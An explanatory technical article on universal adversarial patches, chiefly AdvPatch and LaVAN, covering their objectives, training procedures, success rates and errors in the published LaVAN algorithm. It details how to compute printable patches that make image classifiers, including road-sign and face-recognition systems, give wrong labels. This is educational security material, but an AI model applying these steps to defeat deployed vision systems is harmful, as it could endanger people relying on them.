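# Universal adversarial patches: how AdvPatch and LaVAN fool image classifiers, and why newer attacks are measured against them

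## What is an adversarial patch, and how does it differ from other attacks on image classifiers?

An adversarial patch is a small block of pixels, computed in advance, that makes an image classifier return the wrong label when it appears in the picture. An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "stop sign". The patch often looks like a garish sticker, and it doesn't have to cover the object being classified. If the patch is placed next to a banana, a person still sees a banana with a sticker beside it, but the classifier's output changes to, say, "toaster".

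Two papers set the pattern for later patches. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced a printable patch, now usually called AdvPatch, for use in any scene. A few weeks later, *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) introduced a much smaller one that exists only in the image file. Both patches are universal, meaning that each works on many images, including images not used to make it. Under the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, they are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes only the input to the trained classifier.

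### From pixels to an answer

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. Inception v3, a classifier that AdvPatch and LaVAN both attacked, takes in 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, so its input is a list of 268,203 numbers, which LaVAN scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, using weights fixed during training, and outputs one score, called a logit, for each class. A network trained on the usual version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes and therefore 1,000 logits.

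Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The classifier turns them into probabilities with softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Suppose there are only three classes, with logits of 5 for banana, 2 for toaster and 1 for notebook. The powers are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, banana. An attacker who wants "toaster" has to raise the toaster logit by more than 3 relative to the banana logit. Raising it from 2 to 6, with the other logits unchanged, would give toaster a probability of about 73%.

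An attacker uses the gradient to decide which pixels to change. During training, a program calculates how the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker can run the same kind of calculation while keeping the weights fixed and varying the pixels. The resulting gradient gives, for each colour value in the picture, the rate at which the toaster logit would rise if that value rose. The attacker changes the values slightly in the direction that raises the logit, recalculates, and repeats. The steps have to be small because the gradient describes the network only near the current picture.

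### A little everywhere, or a lot in one place

An attacker who could change anything could swap the whole photograph for a picture of a toaster, so every attack comes with a limit on what the attacker may change. In the classic version, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than a small amount, ε (epsilon). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a one-step way to do this, the fast gradient sign method, which calculates the gradient of the error, then adds ε to every pixel value where the gradient is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), shows the method applied to a photograph of a robin. The classifier VGG-19 labelled the original correctly with 98.23% confidence, but gave a wrong label after changes of at most 4/255 per pixel, which are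 too faint for a person to notice.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such faint changes can matter by using a purely linear score, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the total increase is ε times the average size of the weights times the number of values. With ε at 0.007, the figure they used on one ImageNet network, and an invented average weight of 0.01, the score rises by almost 19 over 268,203 values, more than enough to close a gap of 3. Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because its increases and decreases largely cancel out. Real networks are not linear, but they argued that these networks are linear enough for the same reasoning to apply.

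A patch attack works under the opposite constraint. Most pixels may not change at all, and a few may take any value a pixel can hold. The formula, in the notation that Karmon and colleagues used with d standing for their δ, is

`x' = (1 - m) * x + m * d`

Here x is the original image, d is the patch, x' is the altered image, and m is the mask, a grid of the same size that holds a 1 wherever the patch goes and a 0 everywhere else. The multiplication goes pixel by pixel. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, give the same formula as the general definition of a patch attack. On a grey image of four by four pixels, with a patch in the lower right corner, it works out like this:

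```
image x            mask m     patch d            result x'
0.2 0.2 0.3 0.3    0 0 0 0    0.0 0.0 0.0 0.0    0.2 0.2 0.3 0.3
0.2 0.5 0.5 0.3    0 0 0 0    0.0 0.0 0.0 0.0    0.2 0.5 0.5 0.3
0.1 0.5 0.5 0.2    0 0 1 1    0.0 0.0 1.0 0.0    0.1 0.5 1.0 0.0
0.1 0.1 0.2 0.2    0 0 1 1    0.0 0.0 0.0 1.0    0.1 0.1 0.0 1.0
```

In the top left corner the mask is 0, so the result is 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.0, and the pixel keeps its original value of 0.2. In the bottom right corner the mask is 1, so the result is 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.0, and the patch's value of 1.0 replaces the original. Twelve pixels are unchanged, while the other four have changed by as much as 0.8. Under the classic constraint with ε at 0.02, all sixteen could have changed, but a pixel at 0.2 would have had to stay between 0.18 and 0.22.

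An adversarial patch replaces the part of the image it covers instead of adding to it, just as a sticker on a table hides the part of the table under it from a camera. Nobody can physically add 0.02 to every pixel of a scene, and a change that faint would hardly survive printing anyway. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, a 2016 study of face recognition, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues found that printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel. That would swamp their faint digital attack on a whole face, which changed each pixel by 1.7 on average.

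### Terms for describing an attack

A universal attack uses one pattern for many images, such as a single sticker design that makes a classifier answer "toaster" for both a photograph of a kitchen and a photograph of a street. An image-specific attack has to be computed anew for each picture. (Sharma and colleagues also use "universal" to mean that an attack is independent of the model, which is a separate matter.) Universal attacks are harder to achieve. Brown and colleagues point to an experiment in which changing one pixel of a 32 by 32 image, 0.1% of the picture, fooled a classifier on most images, provided that the attacker chose the pixel anew for each image and any wrong answer counted. The universal patches that Brown and colleagues made had to be far larger. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) found universal attacks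 much harder than single-image ones on models that answer questions about pictures, because the sensitive regions lie in different places in different images. Its patches are several separate grid cells rather than one sticker, so the comparison is loose.

An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a specific wrong label, such as "toaster", and untargeted if any wrong label will do, as when someone wants a face-recognition system to identify her as anyone but herself.

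In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can calculate gradients. Anyone who downloads Inception v3 with its weights can do this. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the internals but may be able to submit pictures and see the model's answers. Sharif and colleagues attacked a commercial face-recognition product this way. Another black-box method is transfer, in which the attacker makes the pattern using a model whose internals are available and then tries it on the target model.

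Attack success rate is the share of test images on which the attack reaches its goal, so it is hard to interpret unless the goal is stated. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put a printed sticker on a coffee mug and photographed it from fourteen positions. Inception v3 labeled ten of the photographs "cash machine", which was the target, and the other four "pitcher". The targeted success rate was therefore 71.4%, while the untargeted rate, which counts any wrong label, was 100%.

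An attack's measured success rate also depends on which test images are counted. For their road-sign tests, Eykholt and colleagues counted only views in which the classifier recognised the clean object, to avoid counting its ordinary mistakes as successes. Guo and colleagues define the rate over all the altered images. Under that definition, if a classifier mislabels a fifth of clean photographs, a fifth of an untargeted attack's "successes" could be mistakes the classifier would have made anyway.

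### What came before the patch

About a year before AdvPatch, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern that would change a classifier's answer when added to almost any photograph. Their procedure works through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern already changes an image's label, the procedure moves on. Otherwise, it finds the smallest extra change that would make the classifier put that image in another class, adds it to the pattern, and then trims the pattern back to the permitted strength.

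They computed patterns from 10,000 images and tested them on 50,000 others. No pattern could change a pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The patterns changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of the new images, depending on the network. This "fooling ratio" counts any change of label, even if the original label was wrong. A pattern made from only 500 images fooled GoogLeNet, one of the six networks, on more than 30% of unseen images. The patterns also transferred between networks. One made on VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of labels on the other five.

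That result is strong, but the attacker must be able to edit the image file, since the pattern covers every pixel. The attack was also untargeted. The classifier gave many images one of a handful of dominant labels, which resulted from the calculation rather than the attacker's choice. A universal patch changes only one region of the image and can target a class the attacker chooses.

Meanwhile, other researchers were testing adversarial images outside the computer. For *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight on. Some of the photographed images still fooled the classifier, but each print was a complete altered picture, so the method was of little use against a camera pointed at a real room.

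Sharif and colleagues came closer to a patch with their eyeglass frames. They printed a coloured pattern on glossy paper for about $0.22 and stuck it to a real pair of glasses. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image. To keep the pattern working when the wearer moved, they optimised it over a set of photographs of that person, shifting the frames by up to three pixels and rotating them by up to four degrees at each step. All three wearers avoided recognition in at least 80% of their photographs, although one needed larger frames against one of the two networks. Impersonation was less consistent. One man was recognised as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of his pictures, while another was recognised as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%. The frames tolerate changes of pose, but they sit in one position and are made for one face, so a new wearer would need a new pattern optimised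 on their own photographs.

Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white strips on a real stop sign, and a small road-sign classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of sampled frames from a car driving towards it. The classifier distinguished only 17 kinds of sign, and the researchers cropped each image by hand. When they cropped somewhat at random instead, the targeted success rate fell to 70% on average. Their method also uses a mask of zeros and ones, but they placed it over the weak spots of this particular sign. They computed the pattern for that sign alone, and needed separate stickers for the coffee mug and a microwave oven.

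Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) dealt with viewpoint more thoroughly in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, for which they 3D-printed a turtle with altered colouring. At each step of computing the colouring, they sampled random camera distances, rotations, lighting and other conditions, and improved the average result across the samples. They named this technique expectation over transformation, and Brown and colleagues adapted it for their patch. Of 100 photographs of the turtle, taken from many sides, Inception v3 labelled 82 "rifle", gave 16 another wrong label, and labelled 2 correctly. It labelled a baseball made the same way "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs. But the altered colouring covers the entire object, which the attacker has to manufacture, so the method can't change the label of a turtle that is already in the room.

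*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) criticizes earlier physical attacks in general because the attacker has to tamper with each object she wants misclassified. It proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead, but the attacker then needs access to the camera. With a universal patch, she places the patch next to the object and doesn't need access to the object or the camera.

An adversarial patch suits an attacker who cannot change the image file but can put something in view of the camera. Sharif and colleagues had already described an attacker who controls her own appearance but not how the scene is turned into data, and Eykholt and colleagues had described one who cannot access a car's systems but can alter objects along the road. With a universal patch, the attacker no longer needs to know what else will be in the picture. She doesn't need to be able to make the patch either,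 because, as Brown and colleagues pointed out, one person with the skill and access to a model's gradients could compute it and post it online for others to print. The patch is plainly visible, which would be a serious drawback if people checked what the camera recorded, but many classifiers run without anyone looking at each image.

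## How is AdvPatch made, and what did its authors find?

Brown and colleagues made AdvPatch by pasting a patch into successive batches of photographs at random positions, sizes and angles. With each batch, they adjusted the patch's pixels to make the classifier more likely to label the photographs "toaster". Because they adjusted the same patch on many different photographs, it came to work in most pictures.

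### The objective

They stated the goal in one line:

`p̂ = argmax_p E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]`

A(p, x, l, t) is the photograph x with the patch p pasted in at location l, after a transformation t such as a rotation or a change of size. Pr(ŷ | ...) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class ŷ for that picture. E is the expectation, or average, over random draws of the photograph, the location and the transformation. The attacker wants argmax_p, the patch p that makes this average as high as possible.

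The logarithm affects which patch scores higher. Suppose patch A gives "toaster" a probability of 0.99 on two photographs and 0.001 on a third, while patch B gives it 0.6 on all three. Patch A has the higher average probability, 0.66 against 0.60. But the natural logarithm of 0.001 is −6.9, which lowers patch A's average log probability to −2.3, against −0.5 for patch B. Patch B therefore scores higher on the objective, and it makes the classifier answer "toaster" on all three photographs instead of only two.

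The logarithm also concentrates training on pictures that the classifier doesn't yet label as the target. With softmax, raising the target's logit increases its log probability at a rate of 1 minus the target's current probability. Raising any other logit decreases it at a rate equal to that class's probability. If the target is toaster, and banana is at 93.6%, toaster at 4.7% and notebook at 1.7%, the rates are +0.953 for toaster, −0.936 for banana and −0.017 for notebook. An update therefore pushes toaster up and banana down, and gives notebook almost no weight. Once toaster reaches 99%, its rate is 0.01, so that picture contributes very little to the next update.

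### Expectation over transformation

The averaging over transformations comes from Athalye and colleagues, who made the 3D-printed turtle. They also limited how different the altered image could look from the original, on average over the same transformations. Before they tried solid objects, they tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with its own randomly chosen target class. They put every altered photograph through 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness change and noise. On average, the classifier gave the target class 96.4% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the unaltered photographs. The attack was robust but not universal, because each photograph needed its own calculation.

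Brown and colleagues added the photograph itself to the list of things drawn at random and removed the limit on visible difference, as they explained in the workshop version of their paper. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes the result as expectation over transformation combined with the mask from the eyeglass attack.

Athalye and colleagues found that an adversarial image generally needs larger changes to withstand a wider range of transformations. Patch pixels can already take any valid value, so an attacker who wants a patch to work under more conditions can make it bigger but can't simply make the change stronger.

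The technique is still in use. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) uses it to train patches that an object detector misidentifies as stop signs. Training starts from either plain grey or a chosen picture.

### How the patch gets into the picture

Because the patch moves, shrinks and tilts, its mask has to move with it:

`A(p, x, l, t) = t(m * p) + (1 - t(m)) * x`

In this formula, t includes the move to location l. The first term is the transformed patch on an otherwise empty frame, and the second is the photograph with a hole of the same shape. The workshop paper has t(1 − m) in the second term. Taken literally, that would also shrink the photograph's part of the mask and leave a blank border around the frame. Brown, Mané and colleagues avoid this problem in their released notebook, *Code from Adversarial Patch*, by transforming the mask first and then subtracting it from 1.

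The attacker needs to know how changing each pixel of the patch would affect the classifier's output, although the classifier receives only a pasted, tilted and resized copy. The attacker can calculate this because each pixel of the copy is a weighted average of a few neighbouring pixels in the original patch. Suppose that after a small rotation, one pixel in the picture equals 0.7 times patch pixel a plus 0.3 times patch pixel b. If the gradient of the log probability with respect to that picture pixel is 0.2, it contributes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to the gradient for a and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the gradient for b. The program repeats this for every pixel the patch covers and adds up the contributions to each original patch pixel.

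The weights, 0.7 and 0.3 here, depend on the angle, size and position. The program draws these three values at random before the calculation and keeps them fixed during it, so it doesn't need a gradient for the angle itself. Athalye and colleagues relied on the same property for their turtle. For a given camera position, each pixel in a simple rendering of a solid object is a weighted sum of pixels in its surface colouring, plus a constant.

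### One training step

The released code stores the patch as a 299 by 299 image and starts with every value at mid-grey. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of photographs at random.
2. For each photograph, it draws a patch size between 10% and 100% of the frame's width, a rotation of up to 22.5 degrees either way, and a position that keeps the patch inside the frame.
3. It transforms the patch, pastes it in through a circular mask, and clips any pixel value that falls outside the valid range.
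4. It runs the classifier on the altered photographs and calculates the loss, which is the average log probability of "toaster" with the sign reversed.
5. It works backwards through the classifier and the pasting operation to get the gradient for each patch pixel.
6. It moves the patch pixels a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The classifier's weights and the photographs stay as they were.

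If the program picks a size of 40%, for example, the patch is a disc about 120 pixels across, and its centre can lie up to 90 pixels from the middle of the frame in each direction. The loss depends only on the probability of "toaster", not on the photographs' true labels, so the attacker can use any pictures without knowing what is in them.

For a patch aimed at one network, Brown and colleagues repeat the step 500 times. During training, the disc covers from 0.8% to 78.5% of the picture, a wide range that worked well in practice according to a comment in the code. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library for testing classifiers, includes this attack in its *art.attacks.evasion* module. Its default settings have the same rotation limit, size range, step size and number of steps, so running it unchanged is close to using the original training procedure.

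### Why averaging makes the patch universal and robust

Averaging over photographs makes the patch universal. A patch optimised on a single photograph could depend on that photograph's background. For instance, an edge in the background might complete a toaster-like outline, and the gradient would favour pixels that used the edge. Those pixels might not help in a photograph without it. Over hundreds of steps on different photographs, adjustments that suit one background tend to cancel out, while adjustments that raise the toaster logit on nearly any background add up.

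A re-implementation in UvA DLC Notebooks' *Tutorial 10*, from a deep learning course at the University of Amsterdam, provides some evidence that this carries over to new pictures. Its code optimises patches on 4,500 ImageNet photographs and holds out another 500. In most of the experiments, the patches did as well on the held-out photographs as on the others. The tutorial attributes this to the patch's small size, which leaves little room to memorise particular images.

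Averaging over placements makes the patch robust in the same way, since a pattern that works only in the top left corner, or only when exactly upright, scores badly on most of the sampled placements. But the patch is robust only to the range of conditions the program sampled, and widening that range has a drawback, which Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) measured for rotation in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*. They used Brown and colleagues' method to optimise patches for 100 target classes on ResNet-50, varied the range of angles allowed during optimisation, and tested the patches on 512 images at every angle up to a half-turn either way. Patches optimised over a wide range of angles had a higher average success rate across all angles, but a lower peak. They suggest that the best pixels for a part of the patch differ from one angle to another, so the optimised patch is a compromise.

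AdvPatch's rotation limit of 22.5 degrees is thus a choice that suits a roughly upright sticker, but it gives little indication of whether an upside-down one would work. Patches tolerate changes in size better. Fendley and colleagues found that patches optimised at large sizes were more likely to work at small sizes than patches optimised at small sizes were to work at large ones. They attribute this to coarse patterns, which survive shrinking when fine detail would not. The finding is consistent with the wide size range in the original code.

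The released code doesn't vary lighting, blur or the colours a printer can produce. Brown and colleagues wrote that an attacker doesn't need to know the lighting in advance, but nothing in this training procedure was designed to make the patch work under different lighting.

### The digital experiments

Brown and colleagues made toaster patches in three ways and compared them with a plain photograph of a toaster. They used five networks trained on ImageNet: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19.

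| Experiment | How they made the patch | Where they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, single model | Optimised it on one network | The same network |
| White-box, ensemble | Optimised one patch on all five networks | All five, averaging the success rates |
| Black-box | Optimised one patch on four networks | The fifth network |
| Control | Used a photograph of a real toaster | The networks above |

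The ensemble patch's objective also averages over five networks. The released code updates the patch once on each network in turn, for 1,000 rounds, or 5,000 updates in all. Inception v3 and Xception receive pictures of 299 by 299 pixels while the other three receive 224 by 224, so the patch also has to work at two resolutions. The researchers later printed the ensemble patch as a sticker.

In every test, they chose a new random set of 400 images for each patch size and pasted the patch at a random position in each image. An attack succeeded if "toaster" became the top answer, so these are targeted success rates. With 400 images, chance alone can move a measured rate of 90% by about 3 percentage points either way, so the measurements are precise enough to distinguish the broad shapes of the curves but not small differences between them. The ensemble figure is an average over five networks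 and could hide a weak result on one of them.

The patch sizes are shares of the picture's area, and the released code converts them to diameters on that basis. A disc that covers 10% of a 299 by 299 picture is about 107 pixels across, more than a third of the picture's width. If the 10% referred to width, the disc would cover less than 1% of the area.

Brown and colleagues published the success rates only as curves. Karmon and colleagues, who made LaVAN, read the curves as showing that a white-box patch has to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. They gave no corresponding figure for the black-box test and didn't distinguish between the single-model and ensemble patches. The same patch works at many sizes, but its success rate depends heavily on size, which qualifies the claim in the original paper's conclusion that the patch fools classifiers "regardless of the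 scale".

The optimised patches look somewhat like toasters, so the control tested whether anything that looks like a toaster would change the classifier's answer. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in the same way, did far worse than the patches. Brown and colleagues concluded that the patch is more "salient" to the network than a real object. They used only one photograph and didn't search for the most effective one, so the control shows that optimisation adds a great deal to an ordinary picture but doesn't measure how well the best ordinary picture would do.

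The black-box test is easier than its name suggests. In the released code, the patch is made using four networks, including VGG16, and tested on VGG19, a deeper version of the same design whose gradients the attacker never used. All five networks were trained on ImageNet. Success on VGG19 alone is therefore weak evidence that the patch would fool a classifier with a different design or different training data.

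Karmon and colleagues quoted the 10% figure while presenting a much smaller patch of their own, so it is worth comparing with measurements by others. The Amsterdam tutorial tried five target classes at three sizes on ResNet-34. These are its targeted success rates:

| Target class | 32 × 32 pixels (2% of image) | 48 × 48 pixels (4.6%) | 64 × 64 pixels (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 49% | 90% | 99% |
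| Goldfish | 70% | 94% | 98% |
| School bus | 79% | 94% | 98% |
| Lipstick | 43% | 86% | 96% |
| Pineapple | 80% | 94% | 99% |

The toaster patch reached 90% at less than half the area that Karmon and colleagues read off the original curves. But UvA DLC Notebooks set an easier task, because each patch had one fixed size and always stood upright, so only its position and background varied. The tutorial also computed these rates on the full set of images, most of which it had used to make the patches. The two results are compatible, and the gap gives a rough idea of how much extra area AdvPatch needs to work at many sizes and angles.

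The table also shows that the success of small patches depends on the target class. When patches covered 2% of the image, success ranged from 43% for lipstick to 80% for pineapple, and toaster was the second hardest of the five targets. Fendley and colleagues tested 100 target classes and also found that success depended strongly on the target. Brown and colleagues plotted curves only for toaster, so those curves can't show how an average class would do.

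Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, later tested the attack, which they call Google Patch, with toaster as the target and a square patch covering 14% of the picture. Among images that each network had classified correctly beforehand, the attack succeeded on 99.1% with ResNet-50, 100% with VGG16, and 99.8% and 97.9% with two sizes of Swin Transformer, a type of network that didn't exist in 2017. Their formula for the success rate assumes that an altered picture is generated for each test image, so the figures show that a patch of this size can control these networks, but not that a single patch would do so in every picture.

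### The disguised patches

Anyone who knows about the attack can tell what a patch that looks like a toaster is for. The likeness comes from the optimisation, which builds up whatever features raise the toaster logit. The patches in the Amsterdam tutorial also resemble their targets. Its smallest goldfish patch clearly shows a goldfish, while the larger ones are more abstract, with the right colours and what might be eyes.

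Brown and colleagues therefore tried to make the patch look like something else. In the method section of their paper, they propose a hard limit on how far any value in the patch may move from a chosen starting picture:

`||p - p_orig||_∞ < ε`

The left side is the largest difference between the patch and a decorative pattern at any single pixel value. The classic limit on faint attacks works the same way, but it covers the whole image and measures the difference from the original photograph.

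For the experiments, they describe a softer version, in which they minimised the patch's L2 distance from a tie-dye pattern. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. The released code adds a penalty to the loss based on the squared differences, multiplied by a weight that the attacker sets. The optimisation then balances a high probability of "toaster" against a close match to the tie-dye.

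The hard limit and the penalty allow different patterns. Changing one value by 0.4 adds the same penalty as changing four values by 0.2 each, because both add 0.16 to the sum of squares. A hard limit of 0.3 would allow the four smaller changes but not the larger one. With the penalty, the patch can differ sharply from the tie-dye in a few places if that raises the toaster probability enough and the rest of the patch stays close to it.

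They also applied a mask in the shape of a peace sign during training. The code can either paint the masked area black and optimise the rest of the disc, or keep the patch only inside the masked area, so that the photograph shows through everywhere else. Both methods leave fewer pixels to optimise, but because the mask is present during training, the optimisation can adjust the remaining pixels to compensate. Adding a peace sign to a finished patch would destroy part of a pattern that had been optimised without it.

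Brown and colleagues found that a disguised patch kept "much of its power to fool the classifier". Karmon and colleagues read the curves as showing that a disguised patch has to cover about 35% of the image to match a plain one covering 10%. On a 299 by 299 picture, that is a disc about 200 pixels across instead of 107. To make the sticker look harmless, an attacker therefore has to make it much bigger or place it much closer to the camera, which makes it easier to notice. Brown and colleagues suggested that people who notice a patch may take it for art, but they didn't test this by showing the disguised patches to viewers.

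## How is LaVAN made, and what did its authors find?

AdvPatch has to be large partly because it has to work at many sizes and angles. LaVAN, short for Localized and Visible Adversarial Noise, drops that requirement, so its patch stays upright and never changes size. Karmon and colleagues wanted to find out whether a small region away from the main object could control a classifier's answer, rather than to make a sticker. Their patch is 42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 picture, or 1.97% of the area.

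Karmon and colleagues first made patches for one picture and one position, then made universal ones. They posted the LaVAN paper in January 2018, revised it in March, and published it that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. The January and March versions differ in ways that affect the discussion below.

### The loss

LaVAN's objective is the difference between two logits:

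`maximise over d:  M(target | x') - M(source | x')`

Here d is the patch and x' is the picture with the patch in it. M(target | x') is the logit of the class the attacker wants, and M(source | x') is the logit of the class the classifier gave to the clean picture. For the photograph with logits of 5 for banana, 2 for toaster and 1 for notebook, the difference starts at 2 − 5 = −3. If the patch raises toaster to 4 and lowers banana to 3, the difference becomes +1, and toaster's probability is about 71%.

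AdvPatch's objective also lowers the scores of the competing classes, each in proportion to its current probability, while LaVAN's lowers only one competitor, with a fixed weight. LaVAN's objective can therefore fail when a third class is close behind. Suppose notebook had started at 4.5 and stayed there. The same changes to toaster and banana would still give a difference of +1, but the classifier would output "notebook" because the formula does nothing to lower notebook's score.

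Karmon and colleagues used logits instead of probabilities because raising one softmax probability has to lower the others. Logits can change separately, and Karmon and colleagues wrote that this sped up the optimisation.

There is also a numerical reason to prefer logits. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017), which used a logit loss to attack image-captioning programs, gives p(1 − p) as the rate at which a softmax probability p rises with its own logit.

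 That rate is close to zero when p is near 0 or near 1. With only two classes, the slopes work out as follows, where "slope" means how fast each quantity rises as the target logit rises:

| Target logit minus source logit | Target's probability | Slope of the probability | Slope of the log probability | Slope of the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 1 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 0.045 | 0.95 | 1 |
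| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 0.047 | 1 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1 |

An attacker who maximises the target class's probability gets almost no gradient at the start, when that class scores far below the top one. AdvPatch maximises the log probability instead, which gives a strong gradient at the start but a weaker one once the target class scores highest. LaVAN uses the difference between logits, whose gradient with respect to those logits is constant. Its loss therefore has little advantage over AdvPatch's at the start and differs mainly once the target class scores highest.

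*Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) studied that later stage using faint targeted changes to whole images. When the log probability was optimised on ResNet-50, the target's lead over the other classes grew quickly and then stalled. When the target logit alone was maximised, the lead kept growing, and the altered images fooled a different network, VGG-16, much more often. LaVAN's patches only had to fool the network they were made on, so its experiments did not require transfer to other networks. A larger lead may still help a universal patch, because the target class can stay ahead even if some backgrounds reduce that lead.

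The constant slope also has a drawback for universal patches, because a photograph that the classifier already labels "toaster" with 99% probability counts as much in training as one at 5%.

Logits also don't always raise the success rate. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tested an untargeted black-box attack on ResNet-50 that tries random changes without using gradients. The attack succeeded on 98.7% of images with a loss based on the difference between logits, and on 85.0% with one based on log probabilities. The log-probability loss reached 99.0% when the attack had a well-chosen wrong class to aim for from the start. Most of the gap therefore seems to have come from not having a target class, and LaVAN attacks always have one.

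### The algorithm, and two corrections

For a single photograph, the procedure runs like this:

1. The attacker supplies the photograph, the classifier, a target class, a mask for the patch's position, and a confidence to reach, such as 90%.
2. The program runs the classifier on the clean photograph and records the answer as the source class. This is the classifier's own answer, whether or not it is correct.
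3. It sets every value in the patch to zero and pastes the patch into the photograph.
4. It runs the classifier on the altered photograph and reads the two logits.
5. It calculates how each logit would change with each pixel value, which gives two gradients.
6. It moves the patch values a small step along the difference between the gradients. The mask keeps the rest of the photograph as it was.
7. It pastes in the new patch and checks the target's probability. If the probability is still too low, it returns to step 4.

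The update in step 6 has the wrong sign in the paper. Karmon and colleagues printed it as

`noise = noise - ε * (grad_target - grad_argmax)`

Subtracting the gradient is right for a quantity that the attacker wants to make smaller, but the objective here is one to make larger. The version that works is

`noise = noise + ε * (grad_target - grad_source)`

Suppose a patch value is 0.50, the target gradient there is 0.4, the source gradient is −0.2, and the step size ε is 0.1. The difference between the gradients is 0.6, so the working update raises the value to 0.56. To a first approximation, this raises the target logit by 0.024 and lowers the source logit by 0.012. The printed update instead lowers the value to 0.44, which lowers the target logit and raises the source logit, strengthening the classifier's original prediction.

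The mistake must be in the write-up, not the experiments, because the printed rule could hardly have produced the reported success rates. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) correctly describes the step in words as a move away from the source class and towards the target. *LaVAN - An Adversarial Patch Attack*, a developer's 2024 walk-through with code, also gets the sign right, with a step of minus ε times (the source gradient minus the target gradient). But *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) reprints the algorithm with the mistake.

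The other problem is that the loss formula subtracts the source logit, while the algorithm subtracts the logit of the highest-scoring class, labelled "argmax". If the program looks up that class again in each round, it will at some point find the target itself. The two gradients are then identical, so their difference is zero and the patch stops changing. A patch that had just made "toaster" the top class at 40% would stay there, short of the required 90%.

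The 2024 code avoids this by keeping the source class fixed. Another remedy is to subtract the highest logit among all classes except the target. That would also deal with the notebook problem, because the program would start lowering the notebook logit as soon as it became the highest of these.

### Pixel values that no image file can hold

Colour values in an ordinary picture range from 0 to 1, but the classifier accepts any number, so repeated gradient steps can take a patch value to 3 or −2.

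Karmon and colleagues distinguished two kinds of patch. Network-domain noise may take any value, while image-domain noise has to stay within the range of valid pixel values. Going outside that range can change a logit much more. For example, if a logit rises by 0.2 for each unit of a pixel's value, moving that pixel from 0.5 to its valid maximum of 1 adds 0.1 to the logit. Moving it to 3 adds 0.5, provided the slope stays the same.

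An attacker can't save a value of 3 in a normal image file or print it. To use a network-domain patch, she would have to change the numbers after the program loads the picture but before the network receives them. Network-domain successes are therefore evidence of the network's weaknesses, but only the image-domain results apply to an attacker who supplies a picture.

The printed algorithm has no step to keep values in range, so following it literally produces network-domain noise. The usual fix is to clip the patch, resetting any value outside the range to the nearest valid one. The code in *LaVAN - An Adversarial Patch Attack* clips the patch before each update rather than after, so the final patch can still contain invalid values.

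### One picture, one position

In the image-specific experiment, Karmon and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with random combinations of a photograph, a target class and a position. They chose positions near the corners of the image, where a patch is least likely to cover the main object. Each attempt ended when the model's confidence in the target class reached 90%, or after 10,000 rounds.

| What counts as success | Share of attempts |
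|---|---|
| Target class with at least 90% confidence | 79% |
| Target class as the top answer | 91% |
| Any class other than the source | 98% |

The top two rows show targeted success rates, and the last row shows the untargeted rate. In 12% of the attempts, the classifier ranked the target first but with less than the required confidence. In another 7%, the patch changed the classifier's original answer, but not to the target.

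The paper is inconsistent about the number of attempts. It describes 100 combinations, then gives 79% as a share of 110, and later reports that 75 of 100 succeeded with high confidence. With about 100 attempts, chance alone could move a rate of 79% by 8 percentage points either way, so the discrepancy makes little difference to the result. For the same reason, a gap of a few points between these figures and another attack's means little.

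The patches were fragile. When Karmon and colleagues shifted one by a single pixel, the classifier returned to its original answer with high confidence. A patch moved to another photograph also failed, unless they copied a border of the original photograph along with it. The optimised patterns evidently depended on the neighbouring pixels, a dependence that averaging over many photographs is meant to remove.

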